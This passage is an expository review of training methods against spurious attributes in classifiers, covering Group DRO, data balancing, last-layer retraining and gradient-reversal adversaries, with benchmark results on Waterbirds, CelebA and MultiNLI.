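# Training against spurious attributes: loss maximisation, group-robust objectives and their need for bias annotations

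## Spurious attributes, groups and three meanings of "maximise"

In machine learning, a spurious attribute is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Most photographs of gulls include water, for example, but the water does not make a bird a gull. A classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water will be right about most of these photographs and wrong about a gull in a field. The same failure occurs in medicine, where more is at stake. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes pneumonia-detection models that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on the disease itself.

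Some remedies for spurious attributes change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Several of these objectives "maximise" a loss, but they use different losses and affect the classifier differently. This section introduces the terms and datasets needed to distinguish them.

### Waterbirds and its groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the usual test case, an image dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Because the researchers created this correlation, they know exactly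 how strong it is, which is rarely true of data that researchers only collect.

Each example has an input $x$ (the image), a label $y$ (the type of bird) and a spurious attribute $a$ (the background). A group $g = (y, a)$ contains all examples with the same label and attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Examples whose background is the usual one for their label are bias-aligned, and the other 240 are bias-conflicting. A bias annotation, or group label, records $a$ for an example, which together with $y$ gives the example's group. Waterbirds has these annotations as a by-product of its construction, but for most other data somebody has to inspect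 the examples and record the attribute.

The classifier $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$ consists of a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer $h$, which turns the features into a score for each label. Some remedies retrain the whole network, while others keep $\phi$ fixed and refit only $h$.

Standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

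$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Every example counts equally in this average, so the 56 waterbirds on land contribute little more than 1% of its terms. To see what happens to such groups, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which *HSFM* (2026), a recent method for making classifiers robust to spurious correlations, defines as

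$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ is the share of group $g$ that $f$ classifies correctly.

Papers weight average accuracy differently. In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They then averaged the group accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the training set, so their average reflects the correlation between bird and background found in training. Roder and Schweighofer use an unweighted average because some of their experiments remove whole groups from training. Their averages are therefore not directly comparable with those of the 2019 paper. The weighting does not affect worst-group accuracy.

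### The standard datasets

Sagawa and colleagues paired Waterbirds with two larger datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because the people who wrote the dataset's sentences tended to use negation when writing contradictions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) still evaluates its method on all three datasets by worst-group accuracy.

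| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM in 2019: average accuracy | ERM in 2019: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Two other datasets are often used. CivilComments contains online comments, which a classifier must label toxic or non-toxic. Its spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, including Muslim, Black and female. CheXpert contains chest X-rays labelled "finding" or "no finding". Zheng and colleagues use six combinations of race and gender as its spurious attribute, which gives twelve groups when combined with the two labels. Their ERM classifier reached 90.8% on average and 22.0% on the worst group, a wider gap than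 any in the table.

Someone has to decide whether an attribute is spurious, and the answer is not always as clear as with a pasted background. Holstege and colleagues point out that negation words may help in judging whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that ignored them altogether could therefore lose accuracy.

### What ERM does with the correlation

The methods that follow historically start from a 2019 result on Waterbirds, where a model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues obtained this result by fine-tuning a ResNet-50, an image network that had already learned general visual features from another dataset. On all three datasets, their ERM models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, and failed only on new examples.

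The 60.0% figure depends heavily on the training settings. In the same paper, ERM fell to 21.3% under a much stronger penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data. Later baselines are mostly higher. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) quotes 72.6% for ERM, Roder and Schweighofer measured 74.9%, and Zheng and colleagues measured 80.3%. A method's gain over ERM therefore means little unless the same researchers trained both under comparable settings.

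The problem persists in large general-purpose models. Roder and Schweighofer also tested three such models on Waterbirds without training them on the dataset. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Thinking reached 70.6% on its worst group, even with a prompt to ignore the background. SAM 3, a segmentation model, reached 38.0%, and CLIP, which matches images to captions, reached 31.5%. The 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set cannot have caused these errors. If the errors do reflect a link between birds and backgrounds, the models learned it in their earlier training.

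### A toy dataset

For example, if a dataset has 500 images of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, the four groups have 475, 25, 475 and 25 members. Holstege and colleagues generate synthetic data in the same way. Their attribute equals the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing, so in testing it carries no information about the label.

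One classifier for these images uses only the background and gives probability 0.95 to the label that usually accompanies it. A second uses only the bird, classifies 92% of each group correctly, and gives probability 0.92 to the label it predicts.

| Group | Images | Background only: accuracy | Background only: mean loss | Bird only: accuracy | Bird only: mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 0.05 | 92% | 0.28 |
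| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 3.00 | 92% | 0.28 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 0.05 | 92% | 0.28 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 3.00 | 92% | 0.28 |
| All images | 1,000 | 95% | 0.20 | 92% | 0.28 |

The background classifier scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. It also has the lower average loss, so ERM would select it over the other classifier. A model that uses both cues need not do better on the small groups. Suppose that the bird cue is equally reliable on both backgrounds. The background then favours its usual label by odds of 19 to 1, and the bird cue favours the label it indicates by 11.5 to 1. The background outweighs the bird cue whenever they disagree, so the best combined prediction gets all 50 bias-conflicting images wrong. ERM still meets its objective, because low average loss on data like these does not require a model to recognise birds against an unusual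 background.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that gradient training can produce nearly this outcome in a small neural network. In its data, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input, the spurious feature, matches the label on most examples. The network learns the spurious feature first, and exponentially fast. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the feature matches the label and to 0% on the rest. The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as inputs are added. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in the toy dataset, the paper offers only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too but does not forget the spurious one.

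### Three losses to maximise

An objective that penalises reliance on the background must include something that the background classifier does badly on. The proposals differ in what they include, and the word "maximise" obscures this difference.

**The largest loss over the groups.** Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied on these datasets, replaces the average in ERM with a maximum:

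$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\big]$$

The maximum only determines which group's loss counts, and training then lowers that loss. On the toy dataset, the background classifier has a loss of 3.00 by this measure and the bird classifier 0.28. Their order under ERM is the reverse.

**The loss of a predictor of the attribute.** An attribute adversary is a second predictor, $c$, that receives the features $\phi(x)$ and learns to tell the background from them. Training improves $c$ and at the same time alters $\phi$ so that $c$ fails:

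$$\min_{\phi,\,h} \max_{c} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)), y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c(\phi(x)), a)\big]$$

The weight on the adversary's loss is $\lambda > 0$. Because of the minus sign, the feature extractor is trained to raise the adversary's loss on the attribute $a$, while the adversary is trained to lower it. The network still minimises its loss on the bird label $y$. On the toy dataset, where half the images show water, an adversary that could learn nothing about $a$ from the features could do no better than a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

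**The loss in predicting the target from spurious features alone.** A network's features may contain spurious directions, that is, directions in the space of features that carry the background. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of $\phi(x)$ lying along them. The shortcut loss is the loss of the classifier's own last layer when $P\phi(x)$ is all it receives. Zheng and colleagues, whose method ShortcutProbe estimates these directions from the network's mistakes, retrain the last layer to make the ordinary loss small relative to the shortcut loss. Apart from a constant factor, their objective is

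$$\min_{h} \; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)), y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(P\phi(x)), y)\big]}$$

Both losses measure prediction of the bird label $y$, and neither involves a second predictor. If $P$ kept exactly the background, the background classifier would have a loss of 0.20 in both the numerator and the denominator, giving a ratio of 1. The projection would remove all the information the bird classifier uses, so its shortcut loss would be 0.69, the loss from assigning equal probability to the two labels, and its ratio would be about 0.4.

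## Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a way of training models for test data that may differ from the training data. Researchers had already applied DRO to changes in label frequency and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious attributes and to neural networks large enough to memorise their training sets, and the size of the networks turned out to matter a great deal.

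### From a set of distributions to a single group

ERM's average loss is a sensible target if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. DRO replaces that one distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$, called the uncertainty set, and minimises the loss under whichever member of the set is worst for the model:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

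Much depends on what goes into $\mathcal{Q}$. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. If that distance is large, the set includes distributions that nobody is likely to meet, and the model gives up accuracy to guard against them. Sagawa and colleagues used their knowledge of the spurious attribute to build a narrower set. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$. Their set contains every mixture of the $m$ groups:

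$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

For Waterbirds, each member of this set is defined by four proportions. The training set is one member, with 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. A test set with half of each type of bird on each background is another. The proportions may change in any way, but the images within each group must keep the same distribution.

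Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss of group $g$. The loss under a mixture is then $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight falls there. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and the objective has two equivalent forms:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

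The form on the right is the one given in the previous section. The form on the left is easier to train with because the weights $q$ can move gradually, whereas which group is worst can change from one step to the next.

### The algorithm

Training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and lowering the weighted loss. With one example at a time, each round goes as follows:

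1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and then a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the network by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, so that the size of the step depends on the group's weight.

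Choosing the group at random already counteracts the imbalance in the data. Even before the weights change, the 56 waterbirds on land are sampled as often in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

An earlier algorithm for Group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they proved that the gap between their own algorithm's result and the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not cover them. Training with their algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary gradient descent for the same number of passes through the data.

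The toy dataset from the previous section shows how fast the group weights can change. Suppose that partway through training a model has an average loss of 0.1 on each bias-aligned group and 2.0 on each bias-conflicting group. All four weights start at 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and a full-batch version of the algorithm updates every weight at once from the groups' average losses.

| Group | Weight in ERM | Loss | Starting weight | Multiplier $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$ | New weight |
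|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.025 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.36 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.025 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.36 |

The joint weight of the conflicting groups rises from 0.50 to about 0.72, whereas in ERM it is 0.05, their share of the data. If the losses stayed the same, two more updates would raise the joint weight to about 0.95. In actual training, the network would learn to classify these groups better, so their losses would fall and their weights would grow more slowly or decrease.

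### Why relying on the background stops paying

Group DRO uses the bias annotations to sort the examples into groups, then trains using only the losses of those groups. The objective has no term for the background, but it discourages reliance on it because such reliance no longer lowers the loss of the worst group, which is what training minimises.

The toy dataset's background classifier minimises the ERM loss by giving the usual label probability 0.95. If it gives that label probability $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$ on the aligned groups and $-\ln(1-p)$ on the conflicting ones. Group DRO minimises the larger of these two losses, so its best choice is $p = 0.5$. The classifier then gives both labels the same probability whatever the background, and its loss is 0.69.

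The bird classifier has a loss of 0.28 in every group, and using the background as well cannot reduce the worst group's loss. If all four groups have equal weight, the background carries no information about the label, so using it cannot lower the average loss below 0.28. The worst group's loss is always at least as high as that average, so it cannot fall below 0.28 either.

This argument assumes that birds are equally easy to recognise in all four groups. If landbirds on water are harder to recognise than the rest, the worst mixture contains more of them, and water becomes evidence for "landbird" within that mixture. A model that minimises the worst group's loss may then still use the background, but in the opposite direction from ERM. Group DRO is designed to keep the loss low in the worst group, which does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the spurious attribute.

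### What happens when the training loss vanishes

A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every group. It therefore minimises both the ERM and Group DRO objectives, and taking the maximum over groups makes no difference. In the algorithm, each multiplier becomes $e^0 = 1$ and the group weights stop changing.

Large image and language networks usually reach this point under standard settings. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.0% on the training data of all three datasets, but 41.1% on the CelebA test set, the same as for ERM. The generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, was small for the large groups and very large for the worst one.

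The paper concludes that Group DRO brings no improvement in this regime. Its results support that for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds, where Group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the data perfectly. One way was a strong L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so discourages large weights in the network. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The other way was early stopping, after one pass through the data for the image networks and three for BERT, the language model they trained on MultiNLI. Worst-group test accuracy changed as follows:

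| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | no benefit | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the two image datasets. When a network cannot fit every example, misclassifying those in the smallest groups raises the average loss least. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 40.4% of CelebA's worst group correctly even in training, while Group DRO classified 93.4%. Because the penalty shrank the generalisation gap, most of Group DRO's training accuracy carried over to the test set. Its average accuracy was slightly lower than ERM's, for example 93.5% compared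 with 95.8% on CelebA with the strong penalty.

### Adjusting for the size of the group

Even with the strong penalty, the generalisation gap on Waterbirds was uneven. Accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group, and by 1.0 for the largest. A group can therefore look safe during training and still do badly in testing. Sagawa and colleagues added a correction that is larger for smaller groups:

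$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The best value for Waterbirds was 2, which adds about 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then continues to lower the small group's loss after it has fallen below the other groups' losses. In ERM the same terms would add up to a constant and not affect the result.

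The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C = 4$ on Waterbirds overcorrected, improving accuracy on the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

### Are moving weights better than fixed ones?

A much simpler method is to give each group a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its share of the data, and minimise the weighted average loss. If this worked equally well, there would be no need to minimise the maximum group loss or adjust the weights during training.

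In theory, whether a fixed weighting can match Group DRO depends on convexity. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex and continuous in the parameters, and the sets of models and distributions are convex and compact, then there is some fixed weighting for which the Group DRO solution also solves the weighted problem. The proof uses the minimax theorem, which allows the minimum over models and the maximum over distributions to be swapped. It does not provide the weights. Finding them is as hard as solving the original problem, and there is no reason to expect inverse group sizes to be the right weights.

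For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. The paper gives a counterexample with two data points and a single parameter between 0 and 1. A compromise value of the parameter gives a worst-case loss of 0.6. But for any weighting of the two points, minimising the weighted loss gives a value that suits the more heavily weighted point and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

The counterexample proves that fixed weights can fail, but not that they do fail for real networks. To test this, Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with training that samples every group equally often, and searched over regularisation strength and stopping time for both:

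| Dataset | ERM: worst group | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Only the MultiNLI result is decisive. On the image datasets, the differences are 3.4 and 5.6 points, and the individual figures have standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.8 points. Group DRO also used the size correction on those datasets, while the fixed weighting did not. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) compared Group DRO with a fixed weighting that depended on group size, and the fixed weighting did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 86.9% against 85.0%.

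### Simple balancing

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared methods more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. One of their baselines, group reweighting, sampled all groups equally often. Another, group subsampling, discarded examples at random before training until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

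| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 61.3 ± 2.0% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 71.8 ± 1.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 78.0 ± 0.7% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

On three of the four datasets, the methods that used group labels did not differ significantly in worst-group accuracy. ERM also did far better than in 2019, partly because the researchers chose its settings, like those of every other method, by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrank to less than two points. Subsampling was also much faster than Group DRO, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through its data, compared with 39.

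MultiNLI remains the exception, and since two research groups have now found a wide gap there, it is probably real. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the gap arises because the correlation is weak. Only about 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn much more than the shortcut anyway. Subsampling removes the correlation completely but keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 examples. In their explanation, that is too few for a model to learn how sentences relate, whereas group DRO can put extra weight on the groups with the highest loss and still learn from all the data.

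Discarding data (subsampling) and reweighting it respond differently to long training. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. The behaviour of linear models may explain the difference. On data that a line can separate, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only those examples determine the boundary, and changing their weights does not move it, but removing some of them can.

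*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for maximum-margin classifiers, removing examples until all groups are the same size lowers the error of the worst group when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large sample from such a distribution tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found a similar contrast when they balanced only the class labels, which requires no bias annotations. Sampling the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, worked early in training. Over long runs, the network overfitted the heavily weighted minority examples, and worst-group accuracy ended no higher than under ERM. On Waterbirds, subsetting, which cuts the larger class to the size of the smaller one, removed some of the already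 scarce bias-conflicting images and lowered accuracy on that group.

### When a high loss means something else

Group DRO raises the weight of any group whose loss is high, whether the cause is a spurious attribute, wrong labels or a harder task. Piratla and colleagues showed this with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The model was too simple to memorise the wrong labels, so that group's loss stayed the highest and Group DRO concentrated on it throughout training.

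Their alternative, Common Gradient Descent, favours the group whose training step most reduces the average loss across all groups. It lowered the worst test loss in this experiment from 0.35 to 0.25. In a version with images of handwritten digits and a deep network, it raised worst-group accuracy from 85.9% to 88.8%.

The same paper reports that Group DRO did worse than ERM in four of five evaluations on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which training and test data differ. This is limited evidence against Group DRO because most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and three of the four evaluations use test data from domains absent from training, such as other hospitals. A mixture of the training groups cannot represent such data. In the remaining evaluation, CivilComments, which has spurious attributes of the usual kind, Group DRO reached 70.0% and ERM 56.0%.

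### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and balancing, as described so far, train the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether this is necessary. A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land might lack the features needed to recognise the bird, or have them but give them too little weight in its last layer.

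ResNet-50 networks were trained on Waterbirds with ERM, then tested on images whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain grey. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network whose training set contained no bias-conflicting images improved from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The networks trained with the original backgrounds had learned to recognise birds well, but used the background when there was one.

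These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could have learned the bird features there. The researchers therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on composite images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top as the spurious feature and a harder image below it as the true one. When the two parts agreed in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression on the same networks' features could still classify the lower image with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks, so networks trained this way are not guaranteed to learn the useful features.

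Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer and fits a new one, by logistic regression, to a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. They took this dataset from the validation data, drawing ten random balanced subsets, fitting a classifier to each and averaging the results. They used an L1 penalty, which removes unneeded features by pushing their weights to exactly zero, and tuned only its strength.

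Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, 88.3% and 88.9% on CelebA, 74.7% and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and 70.1% and 69.9% on CivilComments. The first three Group DRO figures are identical to those published in 2019, so DFR was compared with earlier results, not with a rerun under the same conditions. DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits its last layer to validation examples that Group DRO uses only to choose settings. This gives DFR a real advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set is better balanced.

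Still, if training a new last layer works nearly as well as retraining the whole network, ERM's main fault on these datasets is how it weights its features. Preliminary evidence from LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model that a network can hold both rules at once also supports this conclusion.

### Why retraining works

In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training set, which this account does not explain. They called this a "free lunch". Two of them, with other coauthors, later offered an explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) that takes back much of the earlier claim.

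They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. The largest group dominates that average, so collapse could bias the last layer. Retraining that layer on data that had not collapsed might then repair it by moving it towards a maximum-margin classifier. The measurements did not support this. The features had not fully collapsed on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of at most about 0.5.

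Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the total amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the data that retraining would have held out. Retraining tended to beat ERM only if the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm if they were worse balanced. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing datasets because the researchers set the balance themselves, although it comes from three runs per setting.

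Other factors contributed to the free lunch reported in 2023. On Waterbirds, the 2023 experiments used the better-balanced validation data for retraining. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM networks had been trained with a form of class balancing that damages worst-group accuracy, which left retraining more room to improve on them. When Hill and colleagues retrained without any balancing on held-out data like the training set, worst-group accuracy did not exceed ERM's by more than the variation between runs on any of the four datasets.

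On this evidence, most of DFR's benefit comes from balanced data, as it does in subsampling. Retraining has the advantage of needing balance only in a small held-out set, and it can correct a network whose original training used a poor form of balancing.

### Shifts inside a minority group

Group DRO, balancing and DFR all assume that a group's training examples are representative of that group, which is a strong assumption for a group with 56 images. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when it fails. In CelebA, they restricted the blond men in the training set to those without glasses and the blond men in the test set to those with glasses. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 89.3% to 59.8% under Group DRO, and from 80.7% to 50.3% under a version of DFR that refits the last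 layer to balanced training data.

Their remedy enlarges the uncertainty set (another name for which is "ambiguity set"). The proportions of the groups may still take any values, but now the distribution within each group may change as well, up to a limit. The limit concerns the features $\phi(x)$, the input to the last layer. No example's features may move further than a radius $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where the constant $\epsilon$ sets the overall amount of caution. On Waterbirds, the radius for the smallest group is about eight times that for the largest. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss over this set:

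$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{g=1}^m q_g \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\lVert z' - \phi(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(h(z'), y\big) \;\Big|\; g \right]$$

The algorithm adds one stage to Group DRO. Before updating the group weights, it moves the example's features a step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they leave the permitted radius. It then uses this harder version of the example to update both the group weights and the network. With $\epsilon = 0$ the method reduces to Group DRO.

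On the CelebA test with glasses, the method reached 72.1%, 12 points more than Group DRO. On the original dataset it scored 90.4% against 89.3%, so the more conservative training did not visibly reduce accuracy there. In a second test, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set. The gain over Group DRO was smaller, from 91.7% to 93.7%, and Group DRO unexpectedly did better with this shift than without it. Jo and colleagues traced the anomaly to three landbird species that are wrongly labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. After they corrected the labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the unshifted data, and the shift lowered accuracy as expected.

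The researchers designed these shifts themselves, and nobody knows how often shifts of this size occur within real minority groups. Their method also lost 18 points when the blond men wore glasses, and like Group DRO, it requires a group label for every training image.

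## Maximising the loss of a predictor of the spurious attribute

An attribute adversary uses bias annotations as a prediction target, whereas Group DRO uses them to form groups. The technique comes from domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled data from one source has to work on unlabelled data from another. In that setting, the attribute is the source of each example, and features that do not reveal the source should be useful for both sources.

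### Reversing a gradient

The features $\phi(x)$ go to two heads, the target head $h$ and the attribute head $c$, which is the adversary. With $L_y$ and $L_a$ as their average losses, the objective from the first section is

$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\; \max_{c}\;\; L_y(\phi, h) - \lambda\, L_a(\phi, c)$$

Training could alternate between improving the adversary and changing the features to defeat it, but Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky found a way to do both in a single pass. Their gradient reversal layer, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), sits between the feature extractor and the adversary and has no weights to train. It passes the features forward unchanged. When the gradient comes back through it, the layer multiplies that gradient by $-\lambda$. No ordinary function behaves like this, so *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines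 the layer by two incompatible equations, $R(x) = x$ and $dR/dx = -I$, for the case $\lambda = 1$. One training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Compute the features, and from them both predictions.
2. Compute $L_y$ from the bird labels and $L_a$ from the bias annotations.
3. Update the target head by $\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta \nabla L_y$ and the adversary by $\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \eta \nabla L_a$, so that each improves at its own task.
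4. Update the feature extractor by $\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi - \eta\,(\nabla L_y - \lambda \nabla L_a)$.

Suppose that one weight in the feature extractor controls how strongly the features respond to water. Increasing it would lower both losses, and its gradients are −0.3 for $L_y$ and −0.5 for $L_a$. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is +0.2, so the step reduces the weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is −0.05, so the network still learns to detect water, but more slowly.

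### Learning Not to Learn

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, applied gradient reversal to spurious attributes and justified it with information theory. The mutual information between the attribute and the features is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the attribute. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Kim and colleagues set out to minimise

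$$L_y + \lambda\, I(a;\phi(x)), \qquad I(a;\phi(x)) = H(a) - H(a \mid \phi(x))$$

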